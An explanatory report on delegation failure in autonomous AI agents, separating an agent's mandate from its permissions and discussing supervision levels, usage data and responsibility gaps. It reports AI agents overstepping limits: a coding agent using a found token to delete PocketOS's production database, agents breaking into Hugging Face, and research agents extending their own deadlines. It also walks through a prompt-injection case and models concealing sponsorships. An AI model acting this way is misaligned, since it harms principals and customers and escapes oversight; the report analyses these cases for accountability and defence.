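# Delegation Failure in Autonomous AI Systems: Who Answers When No One Checks Each Action

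## What is handed over when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program that learns from text and can follow written instructions) connected to tools such as a web browser, a payment system or an email account. Setting an agent to work is a form of delegation, which means giving another party authority to act on one's behalf, with some discretion over how.

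Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats delegation as a relation within organisations, in which people delegate because they lack the time, skill or information to do everything themselves, and lose some direct control in return. Mateescu separates assistive systems, which advise while a person still acts, from agentic systems, which act themselves. A program that drafts a refund letter for a clerk to send is assistive, while one that decides on the refund, pays it and emails the customer is agentic. Each payment or message is an effect, a change that the agent makes outside itself.

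Agents also have far more discretion than ordinary software. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to book a flight home in time for a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dentist's appointment if the times clash. The user names the goal, and the agent picks the airline, the fare and the wording of the message to the dentist. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that any request in everyday language leaves some discretion of this kind. Nobody spells out every step, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide how to report them.

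### Mandate, permission and the parties

A hypothetical retailer puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent handles 1,200 cases a day and may refund up to $200 in each. It has access to customer records and can send email. If it refunded the full $200 in every case, it would pay out $240,000 a day.

The agent's mandate is what the retailer authorised it to do, including any purpose, limits and conditions that the retailer stated or that a reasonable person would take as implied. Here the mandate is to settle refund requests under the company's policy, consult the records of the customers who made them, and write to those customers about their cases. The agent's permission is what its credentials and tools technically let it do, which is often more than the mandate covers. The agent may have access to the records of people who have never asked for a refund. It can also use the email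 account that sends refund notices to promise a customer free replacements for life, which would fall outside the mandate even if the retailer never forbade it. A delegation failure occurs when an agent acting under authority that its principal validly gave departs from the mandate.

An agent has a developer, who builds the model or the agent itself, a deployer, who puts it to work and supplies its access, and a user, who gives it the immediate task. In the refund case, there may be two developers: one company that trained the model and another that built the agent around it. The retailer is both the deployer and the principal, and the employee who assigns the day's cases is the user. Customers are third parties, although what they write also affects what the agent does. Someone who installs a coding agent on a personal laptop is the deployer, user and principal at once.

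Under United States agency law, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, an agency relationship begins when a principal shows that a legal agent is to act on the principal's behalf, the legal agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The principal then bears the consequences of what the legal agent does within that authority, including mistakes and judgement calls the principal would not have made. The legal agent owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit this scheme because it assumes only two parties. The model's trainer, the company that runs it, the application developer and the user all shape an AI agent's behaviour, and the user cannot see or change most of what the others contributed. Our retailer can rewrite the refund agent's instructions but probably cannot change the model's training.

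Responsibility, accountability and liability are different, though people tend to use the words interchangeably when something goes wrong. Responsibility is being rightly answerable for an outcome. Accountability is having to explain the outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as a board or a regulator. Liability is having to pay or face punishment under law. The three can fall on different parties. Suppose the retailer's operations director launched the refund agent against staff advice, the customer-service manager has to explain the losses to the board, and a court orders the company to compensate a customer. The director is then responsible, the manager is accountable and the company is liable. Sometimes it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

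### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting others to serve your interests when they know things you do not know and do things you cannot see. A real estate broker may steer a client toward the property that pays the higher commission. The client sees the recommendation but not the reason for it, and cannot easily tell whether the broker looked for anything better. Employers and clients have developed remedies such as pay that depends on results, audits, professional duties, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, most of which work because the person doing the job has something to lose.

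Cheong and colleagues write that liability cannot deter AI agents because they have no assets, reputation or freedom at stake. A retailer that dismisses a clerk for improper refunds gives the other clerks a reason to be careful. Switching off an AI agent that issues improper refunds stops the refunds but punishes no one. Any deterrent has to work on people and companies, such as the developer who trained the model or the deployer who gave the agent access to the money.

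An AI agent can act against its user's interests even though it earns no commission. A provider's training and instructions can build the provider's own interests into the agent, and the user who receives a recommendation sees neither the training nor the instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

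Software is in one respect easier to watch than a person, because a deployer can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends. No employer could do that with a travelling salesman. But the log helps only if somebody reads it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees at the company, which develops the Claude models, would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. Attention is now what is scarce, and a principal has to decide where to direct it.

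### Four levels of supervision

The most cautious arrangement is **approving each action**, in which the agent stops before every step that matters and a person allows or refuses it. Pausing for a decision is common in shipped products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that do so, although the pause may come at each action, at a checkpoint or once for a whole plan. For the refund agent, approving 1,200 cases a day at one minute each would take 20 hours of staff time. Approval also tends to become a habit. If an employee approves all 1,200 refunds, the agent may be excellent, or the employee may have stopped reading the cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the policy states. It recommends recording how long approvers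 take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting wrong proposals to test whether they notice.

In **approving a plan**, a person reviews the intended steps once and the agent then carries them out. The retailer might approve a plan to refund $40 to everyone whose parcel was delayed by a storm. This saves a lot of time, but circumstances can change after the approval, and an agent can depart from its plan. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that users who give no input at the intermediate steps have fewer chances to intervene before the actions take effect.

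**Reviewing exceptions** means the agent proceeds alone unless a case meets a trigger. The trigger can be a fixed rule, such as any refund above $100 or a customer's second claim in a month. It can also be the agent's own uncertainty. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, lets an agent refer a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. If 3% of the refund cases met the trigger, a person would see 36 a day, which is manageable. The weakness is that no one would see the other 1,164, including any that the agent wrongly treated as routine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would assess such handovers by how accurately the triggers fire, how long a person needs to take competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

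The loosest arrangement is **reviewing results only**. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment in which five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before delivering a first draft. They made no permission requests, and during the runs the human only supplied an access key and opened a terminal. In three of the five runs, the agent mistook an old automatic message for a new one and extended its own deadline, by up to 260 seconds. Such errors matter little in a draft, which a reader can throw away, but they matter more when the agent has been paying people and writing to them all day, because the reviewer sees the results only after those actions have taken effect.

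One agent can work under several of these arrangements at once. The retailer could look only at weekly totals for refunds under $20, see exceptions for larger refunds, and require approval for any email that offers more than the refund itself.

### How far practice has moved

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations in which people gave Claude a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Mittal and colleagues attribute these widely cited figures to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the figures cover conversations of every kind on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Collaborative use then climbed back to just over half of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's data from November 2025, and Anthropic (2026) recorded a further slight increase in February.

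However, much delegation now happens in products other than chat, so chat is no longer the best place to look for it. In its June 2026 index, Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork (its agent for office work) took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long Claude Code runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users must approve each action by default. Newer users switch on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often,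 in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is only a rough measure of oversight. Users made 17% of interruptions because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and others because they had enough to carry on alone. The same study found that, across the companies that build on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, and the refund agent sends such emails every working day. Claude itself classified the actions, without a full view of the systems around them.

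People mostly decide what to do and let the agent decide how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, attributes about 70% of planning decisions to the user but only 20% of execution decisions. A prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

AI companies use agents most heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent platform. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day, which requires several agents working in parallel. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every employee hour. Other organisations use agents much less. In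 the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users on business accounts never ran two agents at once.

A survey and spending data from other businesses suggest some caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said that they let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may be partly due to a change in who answered. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a corporate card company, and finds that Sunday's share of weekly business AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share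 of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data are better evidence that employees start it than that they supervise it, since an agent running unattended on a weekday looks the same in these records as one with a person watching.

Agents for consumers are available, but few people seem to shop through them. Mateescu describes how Microsoft's Copilot Actions can book restaurants, organise travel and buy tickets while the user does something else. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use of agents on those companies' services. Most of what researchers have measured therefore concerns software development. A failing test often reveals a mistake in software, but no similar check reveals a refund sent to the wrong customer.

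## Telling a delegation failure from a security failure

Suppose the retailer finds that its refund agent has emailed one customer's order history to another. The agent may have confused two people with the same surname. The recipient may have tricked it into sending the records, or a thief may have stolen the agent's password and sent the email in its name. The email looks the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. A new password would stop the thief, but it wouldn't stop the agent from confusing customers who share a surname.

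Most such incidents can be classified by checking whether the action was within the agent's permissions and whether it was within its mandate. An incident is a delegation failure if the permissions allowed the action but the mandate did not. It is a security failure if the harm depended on a person or agent gaining access or crossing a technical barrier without permission.

### Finding the answers

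The permission question is usually easier because the evidence is technical. It includes which credentials the agent could use, what each allowed, and which tools the deployer had connected. An investigator should look at what the agent could actually do, which may differ from what the settings page lists. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause through its tools, credentials and network reach, minus whatever a working control reliably blocks.

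This only helps where somebody has set permissions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to AI agents over the internet, of which 40.55% exposed tools without checking the caller's identity. A stranger can use such a server without bypassing any control and still not be entitled to use it, so the investigator has to find out who was entitled.

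The mandate question takes more judgement. Salomon and colleagues recommend assembling the mandate from evidence, such as the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions, instead of guessing what the principal secretly wanted. That evidence may support an effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown. A person reviews unknown cases, which do not count as violations by default. They also insist that approving a tool does not approve everything the tool can do.

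Evidence from before the outcome deserves the most weight. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that outcome bias distorts the feedback users give after an action. A $150 refund looks like a breach if the customer turns out to be a fraudster and like good service if the customer was honest, even though the agent had the same policy and facts in both cases.

People and AI judges can agree on most clear cases. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within what their principals authorised. A human labelled 100 runs without seeing an AI judge's verdicts, and the two agreed in 97 on whether the agent had gone too far. In one of the others, the principal had asked an AI agent to send a performer's show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond the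 request, while the AI judge saw harmless context. Real incidents are probably harder to judge, because the test's designers had defined in advance what would count as a violation in that task (sending a full export with guest lists and venue access codes).

### The four combinations

| | Within the mandate | Outside the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Within permissions** | Neither kind of failure, though the result may be bad | Delegation failure |
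| **Outside permissions** | Usually a permission that is too narrow | Security failure, and a departure from the mandate too |

An action can be within both and still turn out badly. If the agent refunds a lamp under a policy that is too generous, the policy is at fault. An action within both can also reveal a dangerous set-up. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a company that sells security technology for coding agents, describe a team of three developers who had switched off approvals on their agents. Two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. A review found the deletions authorised and harmless, as these were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild. But no control would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran. The two questions classify what an agent did, so a dangerous set-up like this one needs to be recorded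 separately.

Security software can fail to detect anything abnormal in the delegation failure in the top right. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) describes an agent that has a valid identity, approved access to customer records and permission to use email, but sends sensitive records to the wrong person.

Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to pay a customer $250, and the payment system refuses because the limit is $200. If the agent reports this and stops, nothing has failed, and the retailer can raise the limit. If the agent bypasses the limit, the manager may have authorised the payment but almost certainly not the method, and the case belongs in the bottom right. An exception is an agent that the retailer uses to test its defences, because that agent is authorised to get past them.

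In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a security failure because neither the agents' permissions nor their task covered the break-in. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called it a "significant security incident". SiliconANGLE first correctly contrasts the break-in with the misdirected customer records, but later wrongly lists it as an example of an authorised but inappropriate action, even though nobody had authorised the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

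The two questions apply to each action in an incident, but they are also worth asking about the task as a whole. *Access Control for Agentic AI* points out that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will buy two of something when the principal wanted only one. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue figures and asks a second agent for a chart. The second agent sends the figures to a service outside the company to draw it. Each agent stays within what it takes to be its scope, but no person would have approved the result.

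### When an outsider tricks the agent

A fraudster writes to the retailer asking for a refund and adds a line telling the agent to forward the addresses of the last fifty customers "for verification". The agent treats the line as an instruction and sends the addresses. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places text where an AI system will read and obey it. The older, more general term in computer security is a **confused deputy**, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority manipulates into using it for them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* describes an agent with a user's credential as a deputy whose judgement comes from a model, and every sub-agent it passes work to as another deputy.

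Whether an incident is a delegation failure or a security failure depends on whose permissions are in question. The refund agent had permission to read the addresses and send email, but its mandate did not cover using those permissions this way, so its conduct was a delegation failure. The fraudster obtained the addresses without permission, which was a security failure. The retailer should record the incident as both. If it records only an attack, it may block the fraudster but leave the agent able to read every customer's address. If it records only an error by the agent, it may not look for the fraudster's other attempts.

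Ordinary text can mislead an agent without an attacker being involved. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, imagine an agent booking an economy flight that sees a banner recommending business class for $40 more. If the agent treats the advertisement as its principal's preference and books business class, it departs from its mandate. This is only a delegation failure, because the site just displayed an advertisement and nobody gained unauthorized access.

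### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live copy those companies depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents to prove its authority, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created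 the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. One command erased the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

Railway's account agrees on how the deletion happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request carried valid authentication and that the API treated it like a command from any script. The software also worked as Railway had designed it. *Postgress volume lost* is a thread on Railway's support forum about a different volume, deleted on 13 April. In it, a Railway employee explains that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Only customers who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

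The agent therefore had permission to make the deletion, but doing so was outside its mandate because nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane relies heavily on a written "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. I would be wrong to base the case on that, since a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened during the run.

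The rules are better evidence. One of them, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. But a developer who requires an explicit request before an agent overwrites code has clearly not authorised it to erase a database on its own initiative.

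PocketOS was a delegation failure because the agent could read the files on the developer's machine and reached the token without getting past a lock or password. A credential that an agent can simply read is part of its effective authority. If the agent had broken into an encrypted store to get the token, this would have been a security failure. The classification is still open to argument because the company never gave the agent the token, and an employee who took a colleague's key from a drawer might be accused of unauthorised access. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that the agent never exceeded the access it had been handed, but "handed" is too strong for a token the agent found itself.

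Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a customer could restrict a project token to one environment. He concedes that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, since these tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, but Abdelwahab describes none that would allow only domain changes.

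Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that both companies had confirmed the recovery. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. The recovery and the new delay don't change the classification, because the agent had departed from its mandate whether or not anyone could undo the damage.

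### Three other definitions

Mittal and colleagues define a delegation failure as conduct that departs from the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. They exclude general complaints, service outages and failures that only reflect limited capability, such as not being able to solve a coding problem. They include some conduct that breaks no instruction, such as flattery, and some that belongs under security, such as bypassing a safety control. The PocketOS case clearly counts as a delegation failure under this definition.

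Their definition covers failures that a check of the finished work would miss. They cite research on "delegation regret", which found that users often regret an agent's overstepping even when they rate the result a success. But the definition depends on the expectations of the user, who may not be the principal. If an employee asks the refund agent to look after a cousin's complaint and the agent pays out against company policy, it has met the employee's expectations but not the retailer's mandate.

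The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on standards for digital identity, starts from the authority instead. In a draft for the foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, set out five ways in which delegated authority fails:

- **Not properly bounded.** The principal grants more than the task needs, sets no end date, or lets the agent pass authority on without limits.
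- **Not properly attested.** No reliable record connects the action to the person who authorised it.
- **Not properly enforced.** A rule exists, but nothing checks it at the moment the agent acts.
- **Not properly authenticated.** An impostor acts under the agent's identity, or the system confirms who is acting and takes that as proof that they may still act.
- **Not properly interpreted.** Every check passes and the agent still does something the principal did not mean, like a person who goes out for milk and brings back the wrong kind.

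All five get worse with time, because authority that was valid when the principal granted it may have lapsed by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to offer goodwill refunds until a storm has passed, and the agent's credential lasts a month. The storm ends on Friday, but on Monday the agent is still paying refunds and the payment system still accepts the credential. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". They also propose that systems check whether the person behind the authority can still direct or withdraw it, since that person may have fallen ill. An investigator applying the two-question test must therefore ask what the mandate was at the time of the action, because a refund that was within the mandate on Thursday was outside it by Monday.

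The list has some problems as a way of classifying incidents. Bucci and colleagues say they are concerned with systems that work as designed, not with break-ins, yet they include stolen credentials. They put the confused deputy under enforcement and prompt injection under authentication, and an appendix also connects prompt injection with interpretation, so an investigator could file the same trick under three headings. The list is better for finding what to repair. PocketOS had a token that allowed too much access, which is a failure of bounding, and a written rule that no mechanism backed up, which is a failure of enforcement.

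Wu and colleagues define the authorisation-execution gap as the difference between what a principal intends to authorise and what the agent does. They trace it to three sources, using the example of Alice, who wants an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. First, her instructions may be incomplete. She has not said whether the price includes taxes, or whether the agent should ask before going slightly over. Second, content the agent encounters during the task, such as a business-class banner, may redirect it. Third, her limits may get lost between agents. One agent picks an 8:00 flight, another finds an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking her budget. Alice pays $263, though each step looked acceptable by itself.

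This helps with diagnosis, because the same overcharge would call for a clearer instruction in one case and a final check of the total in another. Wu and colleagues deliberately treat prompt injection and honest misreadings as forms of one problem, so their definition does not separate delegation failures from security failures. They exclude harmful requests by the principal, tampering with the permission system, and cases where the agent merely interprets or plans badly. The last exclusion is hard to apply because they count misreading an ambiguous task as part of the problem.

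PocketOS shows the difficulty. No outside text redirected the agent, and no limits got lost between agents. The instructions were incomplete only in that a rule named git commands but not volumes. If the instructions were still clear enough, the agent disregarded them, and that failure fits the definition of the gap but none of its three sources. The two-question test avoids this problem because an investigator can apply it without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

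### Whether narrower permissions would be enough

A security engineer might say that "delegation failure" is just a new name for giving software too much access. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes this view, describing the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as a problem of authorisation rather than alignment (making an AI system's aims match those of people). The O'Reilly article concludes that delegation is the security boundary when several agents work together. The PocketOS case supports this view because a token that could only change domains could not have deleted a database, whatever the agent decided.

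A refund, by contrast, can break the retailer's policy and still stay within the agent's limit. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and the agent refunds $150 on day 45. The payment goes through because it is under the $200 limit. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar case and notes that standard authorisation software cannot determine whether a refund within the limit needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent. Lowering the limit to $50 would cut the agent's maximum daily payout from $240,000 to $60,000. But the agent could still pay $50 each to 1,200 people a day who were owed nothing, and it could no longer pay a valid $150 refund.

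The retailer should build the 30-day rule into the payment system, because software handles rules of this kind well. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists budgets, time windows and payment conditions among the terms that are better expressed in automated contracts than as goals in everyday language. But the policy may also allow a refund when the product description was misleading. To enforce that, the payment system would have to read the complaint and judge it, which is the work the retailer delegated to the agent. The system could judge wrongly too, so the retailer can rule out every wrong refund only by giving the agent no permission to make refunds.

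*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) examines the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. These controls determine which services an agent can call, but not whether a particular call is authorised for this task and this user. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) finds the same gap in the research. Several teams have measured agents doing things nobody asked for, but no enforcement mechanism in that literature deals with an agent that misuses a capability it properly holds. The mechanisms also depend on the permissions being right, although people in a hurry grant too much access because narrowing it is more work.

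The disagreement is partly about what "authorisation" means. *Before the Tool Call* counts tying access to a stated purpose as authorisation, and cites an industry study in which 90% of government organisations had no such control for AI agents. If authorisation includes the purpose, it comes close to what this report calls the mandate, and the engineer has accepted the distinction under another name. The engineer is right that access largely determines how much damage an agent can do, but a deployer who has narrowed that access still has to find out whether the agent is making the right choices with the access it has left.

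### Whether every disappointment counts

Many of the expectations people have of an agent are unspoken or unreasonable. Mittal and colleagues exclude general complaints, but still count an agent that apologises too much. That suits their purpose of learning what goes wrong for users, but it would be too broad for deciding whether someone has to answer to a board.

The mandate does not include hopes the user never stated. If Alice asks for a morning flight and gets one at 6:00 when she had hoped for 10:00, she is disappointed, but the agent has kept to its mandate. If she sets a limit of $250 and the agent books a flight for $263, it has departed from its mandate. A listed fare of $245 that comes to $255 with tax is harder to classify, because she didn't specify whether the limit includes tax. Salomon and colleagues would mark this case as unknown and have a person review it.

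The same conduct may or may not be a delegation failure, depending on the agent's instructions. An agent that stops forty times to ask for confirmation is merely cautious if nobody told it how often to ask. If its principal told it to proceed without asking, those forty questions are a delegation failure, although a harmless one.

Expectations still matter as evidence. If five employees who know the refund policy all assumed that the agent would never promise free replacements for life, that limit was probably implied. One manager who wishes the agent's emails were warmer can add that to the instructions.

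## Why responsibility becomes unclear when no one checks each action

Suppose the refund agent pays $80 to a customer who never sent the goods back, although the retailer's policy requires a return. This is a delegation failure, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for it.

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person controlled the act, knew or should have known what was likely to follow, and helped cause the harm. A clerk who pays the $80 by hand meets all three conditions, because the clerk could have refused, had the returns record on the screen, and made the payment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. The clerk's payment fits that description much better than an agent's does.

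### How the conditions weaken

If an employee must approve every refund, the three conditions still formally hold, because the employee sees each case, can refuse it, and has to approve it before any money is paid. An employee who has stopped reading the cases can still refuse them but no longer knows what they contain, although we would still say that this person should have known.

If the employee instead approves a plan, such as refunding everyone whose parcel arrived broken, they control the rule but may not know that this customer exists. The employee's contribution is also less direct, because the agent decided that the rule applied to this customer.

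Review by exception with a $100 trigger would let the $80 refund through unseen. The person who reviews the day's 36 exceptions had no control over the refund, but whoever chose the trigger did, perhaps months earlier and with no particular customer in mind.

A manager who reads only weekly totals will not notice an $80 mistake in a total of $336,000, made up of 8,400 refunds averaging $40 each. The manager can restrict or stop the agent the next week but could not have stopped that payment. If tests found that 1% of refunds are wrong, the manager should expect about 12 wrong refunds a day but would not know which ones they were.

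So as supervision loosens, people still have control and knowledge, but both become more general and shift to the decisions people made when they set up the agent. They are also divided among several parties. The developer could change how the model interprets a returns record but has never seen this retailer's policy. The retailer, as deployer, wrote the policy and connected the payment system but cannot retrain the model. The user, the employee who assigned the day's cases, can probably change neither the model nor the policy. All three contributed to the $80 payment, and each has a partial excuse.

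The PocketOS deletion had the same structure. PocketOS, Railway and the companies behind the coding agent and its model each contributed, and a different choice by any of them might have saved the data.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that some cases of this kind leave nobody responsible. His argument starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle that worked normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

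Sometimes no one is responsible. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and it falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the loss.

Machines that learn while they operate would make it common for no one to be clearly responsible for a harm. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation, and that a system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make errors. No manual could have warned the building's operator about this error. Making a supervisor responsible does not always work either, because some machines have more information than their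 supervisors or act too fast for them. Matthias adds that if an expert could watch over every machine, the machines would be unnecessary. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some harms.

This argument also applies to the refund agent, even if its model learns nothing between updates. Nobody can list what the agent will do with every email a customer might write, so it has no manual in Matthias's sense, and responsibility cannot pass neatly from manufacturer to operator.

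The argument is weaker on statistical knowledge. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the fact that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, because such a figure does not guarantee against errors. Similarly, a known error rate does not guarantee that any single refund is correct. But a retailer that expects 12 wrong refunds a day and launches the agent anyway has chosen to run a process that makes those errors. Matthias comes close to this point in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings. He sets that aside as "a different point", but it is the main point for someone deciding whether to delegate.

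### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. Their account is more useful to a principal, because an organisation can close one gap and leave another open.

Matthias's gap is the **culpability gap**, in which something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. It predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and corporations had long produced harms for which no individual was clearly at fault.

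A **moral accountability gap** arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why the diagnosis is cancer. The retailer's employee may be unable to tell a customer why the agent refused a refund. The retailer could accept full blame for the refusal and still be unable to explain it.

The **public accountability gap** concerns government. A caseworker who decides on a benefit claim meets the claimant and can face questions about the decision. When an agency automates these decisions, much of the caseworker's discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees.

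The **active responsibility gap** arises before any harm occurs, when people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their side effects is not her concern. They also imagine soldiers who know the law of war but use a new weapon illegally because they have too little training on it or cannot resist pressure from superiors. Reviewing only results makes this gap more likely. The operations director may assume that customer service is watching the refund agent, while customer service assumes that the software team is.

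Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to worry about unclear responsibility. People who expect to be excused have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People still want to blame someone, and they may choose a scapegoat, such as the worker who was nearest the agent.

### The sceptics and the problem of many hands

Other philosophers think that people can assign responsibility well enough through existing practices. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who deny that a genuine gap exists. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology, while Königs asks gap theorists to specify when gaps occur and why they would be bad. Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons, rejects the premise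 that a commander has no control over the harm the weapons do, and argues that a superior can be responsible by being in command. An operations director who can launch, restrict and stop the refund agent has much the same kind of command.

Khomkhunsorn argues that there is no culpability gap, but that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

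Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci examine, accept that there may be gaps in culpability but see nothing new in them. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse through nobody's fault if the builders took all reasonable precautions, the risk was as low as the technology allowed, and nobody had to bear an avoidable share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this restates the problem, because the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care for AI. Their reply is a good one for agents because a retailer has no standard table for how many of 1,200 refunds to check, whereas an engineer can look up the load a bridge must carry.

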